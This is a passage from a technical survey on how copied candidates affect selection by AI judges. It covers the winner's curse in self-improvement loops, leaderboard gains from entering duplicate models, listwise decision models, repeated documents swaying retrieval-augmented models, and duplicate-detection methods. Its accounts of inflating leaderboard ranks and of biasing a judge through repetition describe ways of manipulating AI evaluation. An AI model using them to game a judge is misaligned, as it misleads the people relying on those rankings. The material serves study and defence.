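The luck that helps an entry win also inflates its score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. In the earlier example, an idea with a true quality of 6 enters four times and its best score averages 7.03. A funder who trusts that score will expect an idea about a point better than the one it gets.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the size of this effect for systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a set of test questions. They separate the error that all candidates in a round share from the error specific to each candidate. Only the specific errors contribute to the curse on a fresh set of questions. If true quality has a standard deviation of s and the specific errors have a standard deviation of e, the best-scoring of K candidates overstates its quality on average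 by

κ_K · e² / √(s² + e²),

where κ_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. The same model implies that the chosen candidate's true quality exceeds the pool's average by κ_K · s² / √(s² + e²).

These two formulas show how copies differ from an ordinary best-of-n pool, where a system generates n attempts and keeps the best-scoring one. If four different candidates vary in quality as much as the judge's errors do (s = e = 1), the winner is 0.73 points better than average and its score is 0.73 points too high. With four copies of one candidate, s = 0, so the winner is no better than average and its score is 1.03 points too high. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves more generally that differences in true quality can only reduce this overestimate. It is therefore largest for copies,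 which have no such differences.

Hu and Tang also measured the curse with Qwen language models that wrote four versions of an instruction per round. When the loop reused the same 16 test questions, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Testing each candidate on more questions reduces the curse, but it also makes each round take more computation.

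### Copies on a public leaderboard

Hays and colleagues analyse the same problem for AI arenas. They assume that every vote follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the same strengths for all voters, and that each pair of models receives s votes. A stronger model therefore has a better expected record against every opponent, which rules out the gains that copies can make under a noise-free Borda count. With unlimited votes, the fitted ranking would be correct however many copies a producer entered, so any gain from copying under these assumptions must come from chance.

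Hays and colleagues distinguish two effects of a copy. The "lottery-ticket" effect is the extra chance of a lucky record, and it always helps the producer. The "new-competitor" effect is the change in all the fitted strengths that occurs because the copy also plays against everyone else. This effect can help or harm the producer, since a strong copy takes wins from the other models and a weak one gives them wins. They prove that the new-competitor effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair.

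The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which an extra copy's added chance of winning outweighs any harm from the new competitor. For some positive numbers ε and δ, a set of leaderboards must together account for at least a share ε of the producer's possible payoff. On each of these leaderboards, the model must have at least a chance δ of finishing first, and there must be at least a chance δ that none of the producer's models does. If the arena also has enough models and enough votes per pair, one more copy raises the producer's expected payoff. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a model with no chance of finishing first, whose copy would have no chance either, or a producer that is already certain to win.

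The theorem requires many votes because its proof needs the new-competitor effect to be small, although unlimited votes would remove the gain. As votes accumulate, a clearly inferior model's chance of finishing first falls below any fixed δ, and the theorem stops applying to it. With many votes, the theorem therefore covers mainly models that are nearly tied for first place. It does not specify how many models and votes are enough or how large the gain is, and it does not account for the resources needed to make copies.

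Hays and colleagues give a simple example of how large the gain can be. Suppose n producers each have one model, all of equal quality, and one producer enters its model k times. Every entry has the same chance of finishing first, so that producer wins with probability

k / (k + n − 1).

If nine of ten producers submit one entry each, the tenth's chance of being selected rises from 10% with one entry to 25% with three and 53% with ten. These figures come from the previous section's lottery formula with equal weights, although the lottery here is unintended. The producer would need 81 entries to reach 90%, and the arena's operators would probably notice that many.

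One simulation used Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. For each of the largest leaderboards, it generated votes at that leaderboard's average number of votes per pair of models. It then added one to five copies of a model, generated the votes again, and recorded the best rank reached by the original or any copy.

On the Coding, Expert and Multiturn leaderboards, a single copy raised some models by about eight places on average. Further copies raised them more, but each added less than the one before. These leaderboards had fewer than 30 votes per pair, and the models that gained most had many rivals with similar scores, so a small increase in score moved them up several places. On the main Text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair, the gains were much smaller.

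The best and worst models gained almost nothing in rank. Models at the extremes have fewer close neighbours, and a model that never falls below third place can rise by two places at most. But for a company that cares about finishing first, moving from second to first may be worth more than rising eight places in the middle of the table. The average number of places gained therefore doesn't measure a leading company's incentive to submit copies, which depends on how often a copy changes the winner.

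The simulation is also idealised in giving every pair the same number of votes, so each copy brings new votes. On a real site, users cast a limited number of votes, so copies leave fewer for the other models and make all the scores noisier. Hays and colleagues mention this risk but do not simulate it. As a remedy, they propose that producers rank their own models in advance.

### Two identical models on Arena

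*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect on the real Arena site. In March 2025, the researchers submitted two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 (± about 22) and the other scored 1069 (± about 21), with four other models between them on the leaderboard. The researchers limited the test to two copies to avoid taking more of voters' time.

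Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B were also submitted, and they scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap may reflect a real difference in quality as well as luck, so this pair is weaker evidence about the effect of copying.

The site's operators, then called LMArena, disputed the conclusion. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they quoted slightly different scores for the identical models, 1069 and 1054, and pointed out that the intervals overlap. They considered the difference ordinary statistical noise and saw no evidence that the rankings would differ. Singh and colleagues kept the claim in their later NeurIPS presentation.

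The published intervals support LMArena's description of the difference as noise. If they are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the difference between two identical models' scores has a standard error of about 15. A difference of 17 points or more would then occur about 27% of the time.

A copy is useful because scores are noisy. On the same figures, the better of two identical entries should score about 6 points higher on average than a single entry. Overlapping intervals would remove this advantage only if the leaderboard treated the models as tied, and Hays and colleagues report that Arena did not allow ties in rank when they wrote in 2026. The experiment shows that identical models can land several places apart, but it tested only one pair, so it cannot show how much a producer gains on average.

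### Private tests and fresh votes

The wider dispute concerns private testing, in which a company tries several unreleased versions on Arena under code names and then publishes one. Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and counted 27 private models from Meta, all in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included Arena's vision leaderboard. The researchers did not have these models' scores, so they could show that companies had the opportunity to pick a lucky version but not how much they gained from it.

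LMArena replied that any provider could test as many variants as the site could handle. It added that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, and several of the critics worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many versions and keeps the best. Their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in a summary but about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text, and the two results are hard to reconcile. If the versions' scores follow a normal distribution, these gains imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and the result depends almost entirely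 on that choice.

LMArena itself estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A model with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should score about 14 points too high. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning only 51.6% of votes. However, in Hays and colleagues' figures, Arena's 1st and 20th models are about 56 points apart, and at that spacing 11 points span three or four places.

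LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new votes arrive after release. Hays and colleagues agree that a producer cannot profit from lucky private results if the public score uses only fresh votes. If the old votes stayed in the calculation, 3,000 new ones would only halve the excess. Fresh votes help less when all the copies remain on the public leaderboard. They reduce the noise in each score, but the producer still benefits from whichever copy is ahead.

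Arena still lets providers test several model variants before release. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets no fixed limit, though testing is subject to the system's capacity. A version dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, has the same rule. Arena gives the provider the results privately and lists only publicly available models. If it tested a model anonymously before release, it marks the public score as preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. In 2025, LMArena proposed this label only for cases where a provider tested more than 10 models in parallel, and required 2,000 fresh votes to remove it. The current rule applies more widely but doesn't specify a number of votes. A lucky score can still appear at launch, when it is likely to attract the most attention, although readers can see that it is preliminary.

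Researchers deliberately submitted the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B as a test. One can't tell from the counts of private models whether any company entered the same model twice. No model or agent in these studies copied its own candidate to win a selection.

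## What happens when a language model reads a list that contains copies?

In listwise judging, the judge reads all the entries together, so each one can affect how it assesses the others. A copy of idea 8 can therefore change whether the judge prefers idea 3 or idea 4, even if the judge would never pick idea 8. The calculations so far don't cover this case, because they assume that a candidate keeps its score, or its place relative to the others, when the pool changes.

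A copy could take some of the probability the judge would otherwise give other entries. It could also make its content more believable, because the judge reads it twice. Researchers have studied the first effect mainly in decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of options and return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. They have studied the second in ordinary language models that answer questions from conflicting documents.

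### The red bus and the blue bus

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that every option i has a fixed strength v_i, and that a person picks it from a set S with probability

P(i | S) = v_i / Σ v_j,

where the sum runs over all the options in S. The lottery formula for weighted entries has the same form, and so does the Bradley–Terry formula when the set has two members. The sum cancels out of the ratio P(A)/P(B), so the odds between A and B stay the same whatever else is on the list. This consequence of Luce's choice axiom is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Despite the similar name, it conflicts with independence of clones, as an objection by the economist Gerard Debreu shows.

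The usual version of Debreu's objection involves buses. Suppose 60% of commuters drive and 40% take a red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. Under Luce's axiom, the strengths are now 60, 40 and 40, so the car's share falls to 60/140, or 43%. The buses' combined share rises from 40% to 57%, although the only new choice is the colour of the bus.

The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a different model in 1972, elimination by aspects. A person picks one feature at random, with important features more likely to come up, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats with another feature until one option is left. In the example, the deciding feature belongs to the car 60% of the time, and both buses drop out together. The other 40% of the time it belongs to both buses, so the car drops out and colour decides between the buses. The blue bus therefore takes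 riders only from the red one.

| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus | Both buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blue bus | 60% | 40% | | 40% |
| After, under Luce's axiom | 43% | 29% | 29% | 57% |
| After, under elimination by aspects | 60% | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Whether a producer gains from a copy also depends on how the system uses the probabilities. If it samples the winner according to them, copying helps the producer under Luce's axiom, and a third bus would raise the buses' combined share to 67%. Under elimination by aspects, copying has no effect. If the system always picks the entry with the highest probability, the car wins under either model.

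Copying the favourite can even make it lose. Suppose the list contains the car twice and the bus once. Under elimination by aspects, each car gets 30% and the bus wins with 40%, just as vote splitting can defeat the favourite in a plurality election. Under Luce's axiom, each car gets 37.5% and the bus gets 25%, so a car still wins.

*JevBench* (Feng, 2026), a set of consistency tests for decision models, sets two separate requirements for a copy. The original and the copy should together keep the original's share, and they should divide it equally. Feng accepts the independence of irrelevant alternatives for options unrelated to the rest, but not for near-copies, which overlap with an option already on the list. For example, a model that ignores the text and gives every option the same probability satisfies this independence perfectly, yet adding one copy to a list of four options raises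 the copied option's total share from 1/4 to 2/5.

### A pre-registered test of Jev

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested which prediction fits Jev, a commercial decision model from TypeSafe AI. They fixed their hypotheses, test items and analysis code before the first measurement. They made 299,463 calls to the model, including 15,000 to check whether its behaviour drifted during the run.

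Jev had to categorize 1,000 customer messages to a bank (from the BANKING77 dataset, which has 77 categories), 1,000 requests to a digital assistant (CLINC150, 150 categories) and 500 news stories (four topics). For each text, the researchers took the correct label (A) and the wrong label (B) that Jev had given the highest probability in a preliminary run. They compared Jev's answers when the list contained only A and B with its answers when a third option was added. The third option was a label from another subject area, a random label from the same dataset, a label similar to A, a label similar to B, or a paraphrase of B. They tried every order of the three options.

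Their main measure was the logarithm of the odds,

L = ln(P(A) / P(B)),

with a small constant added to both probabilities because Jev rounds to two decimals and often returns zero. Under Luce's axiom, adding a third option leaves L unchanged. The unit is the nat, and a rise of 0.69 nats doubles the odds in favour of the correct label.

Jev often gives slightly different probabilities when it gets the same request twice, so L would move a little even if the third option had no effect. To separate this noise from a real shift, the researchers ran every list twice. If the noise in L has variance σ₂² for the two-option list and σ₃² for the three-option list, the squared difference between them averages

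(true shift)² + σ₂² + σ₃².

When the same list is run twice, the squared difference between the results averages twice that list's noise variance. Half the sum of these squared differences for the two lists therefore estimates σ₂² + σ₃². Subtracting this from the squared observed shift gives an estimate of the squared true shift. The researchers average these estimates and report the square root, which is the typical size of the shift regardless of direction.

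They measured shifts on 647 contested texts, about a quarter of the total, where A and B had each received at least 5% of the probability in the preliminary run.

Every kind of added option changed the odds between A and B, so Jev violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. On the banking and assistant datasets, a label from another subject area received at most 0.1% of the probability, yet it shifted the odds by 0.20 to 0.23 nats, compared with noise of 0.15 to 0.17. A shift of 0.2 nats would move a probability of 70% to about 66% or 74%. Labels similar to A or B caused shifts of 0.24 to 0.32 nats, and the paraphrase caused the largest shifts, 0.43 to 0.52 nats.

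The direction of the shifts fits Tversky's idea better than Luce's. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer and moved the odds toward the correct label by 0.10 nats on average. A label similar to the correct answer had no detectable average effect when it came last in the list.

### How much did the paraphrase gain for its family?

The next table compares Jev's average probabilities on 547 contested texts with the two predictions. The predictions follow from the average shares before the paraphrase was added to the end of the list.

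| | Correct label | Original wrong label | Paraphrase | Both wrong entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paraphrase | 0.656 | 0.344 | | 0.344 |
| Prediction of Luce's axiom | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Prediction of elimination by aspects | 0.656 | 0.172 | 0.172 | 0.344 |
| Measured | 0.640 | 0.236 | 0.124 | 0.360 |

The correct label lost 1.6 points, while Luce's axiom predicts a loss of about 17. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer therefore raised the combined share of the two wordings very little. The paraphrase got only about a third of that share instead of half, though it scored higher than the original wording in 25% of the texts. Jev thus came close to meeting Feng's first requirement for a copy but failed the second.

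Rajput and colleagues reject both Luce's axiom and Tversky's elimination by aspects in their pure form. The log-odds of the correct label against the original wrong label rose by 0.365 nats, 53% of the rise that elimination by aspects predicts. Against both wrong entries together, the correct label's log-odds fell by 0.110 nats, where Luce's axiom predicts a fall of 0.69 and elimination by aspects predicts none. This second result puts Jev 84% of the way from Luce's prediction to Tversky's. The second measure is the relevant one for a producer that owns both versions.

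Adding the paraphrase changed Jev's top choice for 15% of the banking messages. Other kinds of added option changed it for 5% to 6%, and repeating an identical call changed it for about 1%. Among the contested banking messages, the paraphrase changed the top choice for 31%. These counts probably overstate how often the winning family changed, because the paraphrase sometimes scored higher than the original wrong label and could replace it at the top. Jev's overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 85.5% with two options to between 85.3% and 86.1% with three.

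The correct label's log-odds against the original wrong label rose more when the paraphrase came first (0.57 nats) than when it came last (0.36 nats). This comparison leaves out the paraphrase's own share, so it doesn't show whether the wrong label and its paraphrase together gained from the better position.

These results suggest that Jev reads the options jointly instead of scoring each one alone and then rescaling the scores, which would leave the odds between A and B unchanged however many options were on the list. The effect persisted when the researchers gave the options neutral names such as "Option 37" and moved the label text into a description. By contrast, adding up to 128 other questions to the same call moved the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.0006. Rajput and colleagues inferred this from Jev's answers and did not examine its internal workings.

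### Longer lists and other models

The distortion grows with the length of the list. The researchers kept A and B in the first two places and added other labels until the list had up to 255 options. The typical shift was 0.26 nats with four options, between 0.35 and 0.39 with eight, and 0.80 to 1.02 with 255. A shift of 1 nat changes a probability of 70% to roughly 46% or 86%, depending on its direction. On average, the longest lists of unrelated labels shifted the choice toward the wrong answer, and accuracy fell from 85.3% to 81.4%. With labels from the same dataset as the correct answer, accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

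These added labels were not copies, but the result shows that someone who can add entries to a pool can change the choice between two others, even with entries that have no chance of winning, much as crowding can in an election. For a pool of eight the effect is moderate, and a producer would find it hard to predict who benefits.

Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, repeated the test on Laya, a small open decision model, and found shifts in the opposite direction. Each doubling of the list raised the log-odds of the correct option over one fixed rival by 0.24 to 0.54 nats in the released model and by 0.80 to 2.07 nats in a version they had trained further. The two studies chose the rival differently, which may explain part of the difference.

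Khan and colleagues also had the model compare the correct option with each rival separately. In 22% to 38% of the cases where it chose wrongly from the longest list, the correct option won all of these comparisons, so those errors arose from the list as a whole.

Other models vary widely in how much they depend on the list. Feng tested 21 open decision models by adding an off-topic option, removing options, or asking about two options alone. Three models kept the remaining options' relative probabilities within the allowed margin in every test, while the worst did so in a third of them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a similar effect in a language model's survey answers. Removing the answer "not at all important", which had almost no probability, might lower "very important" from 84% to 75%.

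Rajput and colleagues ran the same tests on two other models for comparison with Jev. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then rescales the scores to sum to one. Adding an option typically shifted its odds between A and B by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats, but the paraphrase raised the odds of the wrong family against the correct label by 0.56 nats, or about 75%, compared with about 12% for Jev. A model can thus give copies much more influence because it obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives almost exactly.

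The other comparison model was Qwen3.5-4B-Base, an ordinary language model that read all the options in its prompt. The researchers measured the probability it gave each label's text. Adding one option typically shifted its odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats, far more than it shifted Jev's. The paraphrase raised the wrong family's odds by 0.43 nats on average, so reading the options together does not by itself prevent a copy from taking probability from competing options. These comparisons were exploratory and covered only the contested texts.

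Both comparison models were less accurate than Jev on long lists. With 255 options, most of them unrelated to the text, Jev chose the correct label in 62.7% of the contested cases, compared with 57.8% for Kev-4B and 49.7% for Qwen. Kev-4B had been slightly more accurate than Jev with two options. Rajput and colleagues attribute its decline to the share that an independent scorer gives to every wrong option.

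### Asking about each option separately

Rajput and colleagues also tested a way to keep Jev's choice from depending on the list. They asked Jev a separate yes/no question about each option and chose the one with the highest probability of "yes", which turns a listwise judge into a pointwise one. With this method, adding options changed the ratio between two options' yes-probabilities by at most 0.02 nats.

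Accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower when the model answered a separate question about each option than when it chose from the same options in a list. With 128 options, the gap was almost 16 points (69.3% against 84.9%). Ties explain little of the loss. Even if every tie had gone to the correct label, accuracy with separate questions would have been only 78.5%, against 85.4% with the list.

Jev's yes-probabilities were nearly the same from one call to the next, so under this method random error would do little to raise an exact copy's score above the original's. A reworded copy could still score higher, as with any pointwise judge.

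### Exact copies and copies of a correct answer

The Jev study tested one version of one product on short category labels. It repeated only a wrong answer, using paraphrases drafted by a language model rather than exact copies. The results may not hold when a correct answer is repeated, or for long research proposals, where no candidate is simply correct.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three commercial decision models, Jev, Liquid d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on lists of five identical copies of one correct option. The tasks were choosing tools for a request, finding passages that support an answer, and identifying violated articles in human rights cases. Munot rotated each list so that every copy appeared once in every position. The models' interfaces reject exact duplicates, but they accepted the copies when each had a random name.

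Equal treatment would give each copy 20%. The average gap between the highest and lowest copy was 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, 37 to 77 for Liquid d1 and 51 to 79 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Liquid d1 chose the first copy in 97% to 98% of its answers and GPT-6 Luna Decisions in 76% to 98%. Jev was less consistent, and on the legal cases it chose the last copy more than half the time.

Position seems to act mainly as a tie-breaker for Jev and Liquid d1. When Munot moved the only correct tool from first to tenth place in a list of different tools, their accuracy changed by 2 to 4 points. GPT-6 Luna Decisions lost 13 points, so position can matter for that model even when the options differ.

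Vote splitting is less likely when copies divide their combined share unevenly. In the example with two cars and one bus, the bus won with 40% because the cars divided their 60% equally. If one car got nine-tenths of that 60%, it would have 54% and win.

Munot's lists of copies contained no other options, so they show how copies divide probability among themselves but not whether a group of copies takes probability from other options. Munot also tested lists with several different correct options. The second-highest correct option received an average probability of 11% to 19%, which rose to between 53% and 71% when Munot removed the highest one. An option can therefore receive a low probability because a stronger one is in the list, so a system that discards everything below a fixed threshold may lose good candidates.

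### When repetition passes for support

Copies may have a much larger effect in the evidence a model reads than among the answers it can choose. This matters in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system searches for documents and a language model answers from them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied what happens when the documents disagree and one of them appears twice.

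The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts. Each pair consisted of two tables about the same fictional person, place, product or other subject that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Because the subjects were invented, the models could not rely on what they learned in training. The question asked for the disputed detail and offered the two values as answers. The researchers recorded the probabilities of the two answers and presented every case in both orders.

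They then attributed each table to a source. Source preference was the change in an answer's probability when the sources were added. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. To see whether repetition could overturn this order, Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a claim from social media in three ways:

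| Condition | What the model read on the social media side | Average change in source preference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources, two tables | The same table twice, each time from a different user | 33.90 |
| Two sources, one table | The table once, with both users named in its heading | 6.17 |
| One source, two tables | The same table twice, both times from the same user | 30.04 |

Changes are measured from a baseline in which the models compared one table from a single user with the government table. Repeating that user's table moved the preference by 30 points, while naming a second user without repeating the table moved it by 6. This is nearly the opposite of how a careful reader would respond, giving some weight to a second independent source and none to a repeat of the same claim. All 13 models came to favour the social media claim over the government one in both conditions with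 a repeated table, but they still favoured the government when both users were named above a single table.

The models normally favoured a table with a named source over one without, but most switched to the unattributed table when it appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues compare this to the illusory truth effect in psychology, where people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before.

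The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let repetition alone influence the choice. These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases they did not restore the original order of preference.

They had more success with additional training, which they tried on Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to give the teacher's answer to the unrepeated version whether or not a table appeared twice. If U is a prompt without repetition and R is the same prompt with one table repeated, the training minimised

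0.2 · D(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 · D(teacher on U, student on R),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The first term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour and the second penalises any change that repetition causes. A further 200 training steps used the first term alone.

The researchers trained on newspapers and private individuals and tested on government agencies and social media users, with different fictional subjects. They also added a prompt about source credibility, so the results reflect the combined effect of the training and the prompt. The effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.55 points (79.2%) when a government table was paired with a table without a source, and from 33.2 to 7.2 points (78.3%) when it was paired with a social media table.

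The remedy also weakened the model's preference for the government source over an unattributed table, leaving only 72.5% of the original preference. Against social media, its preference for the government grew from 3.4 to 9.1 points. The method requires access to a model's weights, and the researchers don't know whether it works for other kinds of conflict or in more realistic settings. Deleting the second table would have solved the problem in their experiment, but they point out that repeated information is harder to find in a real document collection and that a system should not delete it without considering its sources.

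The tests also used only open models from 2024 or 2025, which had to answer without first reasoning step by step. Newer models that reason before they answer might be less easily swayed. The facts were also equally plausible, so the models had little besides sources and repetition on which to base their choice.

### Copies as options and copies as evidence

For Jev, a second version of the wrong answer raised its family's share by 1.6 points. In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, a second copy of a table moved the preference by about 30 points. The figures come from different models, tasks and measures, so their ratio means little. A plausible reason for the difference is that a copy among the options gives the judge another way to express the same choice, while a copy in the evidence adds text in favour of one answer, which the model may treat as further support.

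The distinction between options and evidence is less clear in many real candidate pools. Suppose a judge reads eight answers to a factual question and five of them give the same date. Each answer is an option, but the five together also look like evidence that the date is right. As in majority voting, their agreement is evidence only if the answers came from separate attempts. The same may apply to a pool of research ideas if several entries repeat the claim that a problem is important or a method is promising.

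Neither study tested such a pool, so the small effect on Jev is weak evidence that a listwise judge will ignore copies. Schuster and colleagues' one-table condition suggests that it is safer to show a repeated answer once, with the names of everyone who submitted it. The judge can then see how many sources agree without reading the same claim again.

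## How well does removing duplicates work?

Deleting repeated entries before the judge reads the pool would remove most of the effects described so far. A producer would lose its extra draws from a noisy judge, its extra places on a shortlist and the appearance of wide support. But repeats can be hard to recognise. In the funding example, a program easily finds idea 7 because it repeats idea 2 word for word, but idea 5 makes the same proposal in other words. A method loose enough to catch idea 5 may also flag ideas that only share its topic.

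### From identical text to identical substance

The strictest method normalises each text by removing differences in capital letters, punctuation and spacing, then hashes it into a short number. Two normalised texts with the same number are almost certainly identical, so this method practically never merges different candidates. However, it misses duplicates that differ by even one word.

A looser method measures how much wording two texts share. It cuts each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words, called shingles, and computes their Jaccard similarity, the number of shingles in both texts divided by the number in either:

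J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

A 100-word proposal has 96 five-word shingles. Replacing one word in the middle changes five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct shingles, and their Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.90. Replacing ten words spread through the text changes 50 shingles, and J falls to 46/146, or 0.32, although 90 of the 100 words are the same.

Large pools have too many pairs to compare directly, since 4,000 ideas make about 8 million pairs. MinHash, which Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, replaces each text's set of shingles with a short signature. A random hash function gives every shingle a number, and the signature records the smallest number in the text. Each shingle in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the texts' smallest numbers match with probability J. With 100 hash functions, each signature has 100 values, and the share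 that match estimates J.

To avoid comparing all the signatures, the software divides each one into b bands of r values, and compares two texts only if they agree on at least one whole band. At similarity s, a given band agrees with probability s^r, so the chance of a comparison is

1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With r = 5 and b = 20, two texts with a similarity of 0.5 agree on a given band with probability 0.5^5, or about 3.1%. They disagree on all 20 bands with probability 0.969^20, or 53%, so the pair has a 47% chance of being detected.

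| Jaccard similarity | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% |

The curve is steepest near (1/b)^(1/r), here about 0.55, where b is the number of bands and r is the length of each band. That point rises with longer bands and falls with more bands. A pool of eight candidates has only 28 pairs, so they can all be compared directly without banding.

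In its simplest form, SimHash, another fingerprinting method, ignores word order. Each word has a hash of, say, 64 bits. The software keeps a total for each bit position, adding a word's weight if its hash has a 1 there and subtracting the weight if it has a 0. The signs of the 64 totals form the text's fingerprint. If θ is the angle between two texts' lists of word weights, each bit differs with a probability of roughly θ/180°. Two fingerprints that differ in 3 of 64 bits therefore suggest an angle of about 8°, or a cosine similarity of 0.99. Moving sentences around doesn't change the fingerprint, but a synonym counts as a different word.

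Embeddings can match synonyms, but the same cosine similarity means different things under different embedding models. *HindSight* (2026), which matches generated research ideas with later papers, reports that texts about AI scored between 0.91 and 0.98 under the SPECTER2 model, so it uses a cutoff of 0.96. With SPECTER2, the 0.8 cutoff that Si and colleagues used with another model would have merged practically all of these texts.

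One can also derive the cutoff from data. *CopyShield* (2026), a benchmark of copyright defences, measured the similarity of passages from two unrelated collections. The average was 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.095, and the paper set the cutoff 3.09 standard deviations above the average, at 0.625. On the calibration data, this rule caught every true case with at most 0.4% false alarms. However, unrelated texts are too easy to tell apart to be a good baseline for a candidate pool, where all the candidates answer the same request. A better baseline would be pairs that people have confirmed to be different ideas on the same topic.

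Even a well-chosen cutoff may fail, because embeddings mostly measure topic. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) compared language models' answers about named subjects with reference descriptions. The average similarity was 0.88 for answers that showed real recognition and 0.80 for the others, but the two groups overlapped so much that no cutoff could separate them. An invented biography of a computer scientist scored high if it was close to the right subfield.

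The loosest method asks a language model whether two entries are the same in substance, and the answer depends on what "same" means. *Priced Guidance* (2026) uses GPT-5.5 to compare generated ideas with published ones under two standards. The looser standard requires the same research direction and type of contribution, and the stricter one also requires the same central object and defining mechanism. Two different ways of making a chatbot state its confidence might be duplicates under the looser standard but separate ideas under the stricter one. Under the stricter standard, the model judges each pair three times and one "yes" counts as a match, which would favour merging if a system used this rule to remove duplicates.

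Asking a model about 8 million pairs would be expensive, so systems usually apply a cheaper method first. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) describes this approach for proposals to use a scientific instrument. The system uses embeddings to find similar proposals, both within one round of applications and between rounds. A language model then summarises each pair's similarities and differences, and a human expert checks the result.

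Programs can be compared more directly, by running them. Two programs that give the same outputs on many inputs are probably equivalent, however different their code looks. DeepMind's AlphaCode grouped programs this way in 2022 and submitted one from each of the largest groups. With too few test inputs, the method merges programs that differ only in rare cases. It also ignores whatever the tests don't measure, so it can group a slow sorting program with a fast one even though a user may care a lot which one is chosen.

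### How many paraphrases do detectors miss?

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested duplicate detection on news articles. They edited 200 articles the way client newspapers edit agency stories, removing the credit and first line and cutting the last 30%. A MinHash detector with five-word shingles and a cutoff of 0.6 linked 92% of the edited versions to their originals. Three language models then each reworded the same 200 articles, keeping every fact, name and number. The detector found none of the 600 rewrites, whose median Jaccard similarity to the originals was about 0.05. Methods based on shared wording therefore don't protect against a producer that has a language model rewrite its entry.

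The researchers also tested whether other methods can tell a rewrite from another newspaper's report of the same event. This is similar to a filter's task of telling a near-copy from a different idea on the same topic. The researchers set each method's cutoff so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the other newspapers' reports.

| Method | Rewrites found | Rewrites with invented details found |
|---|---|---|
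| Shared five-word shingles | 6% | 11% |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 64% | 55% |
| Five embedding models | 46–75% | 42–63% |
| Shared names, dates and figures | 91% | 78% |

The best embedding model missed a quarter of the rewrites. The 5% figure is approximate because an automatic search chose the comparison reports. In a manual check of 40 of these reports, 21 were about a different event and 7 came from the same source as the original.

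Comparing names and figures works well here partly because the rewriting models were told to keep them. A closely related test flags a later report if fewer than 40% of its names, figures and quotations are new. It flagged only 1 of 100 pairs of independent reports, but it caught only 17% of the 63 pairs in which both articles came from the same source and at least one journalist had reworked it. The test would probably do worse on research ideas, because they contain few names and dates.

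Of 150 pairs that the MinHash detector linked, 27 were not copies but shared standard text such as login notices and report templates. Removing every line that occurred in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct links from 82% to 97%, but also lost 7 correct links. A generator that writes every proposal under the same headings creates the same problem, so a filter should ignore the headings.

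### How the cutoff trades one error for the other

A high cutoff misses near-copies, and a low one merges different candidates. Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, gives figures that show how steep this trade can be. Yang searched a training collection of about 42,000 problems for near-duplicates of problems in six physics tests. Shared shingles revealed none. Embeddings flagged 4,846 pairs with a similarity of at least 0.85, and a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classed 134 of them as duplicates, meaning a paraphrase or the same problem with different numbers. Adding up Yang's counts gives the result for each possible cutoff:

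| Cutoff | Pairs flagged | Duplicates among them | Share of flagged pairs that are duplicates | Share of the 134 duplicates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 17 | 17 | 100% | 13% |
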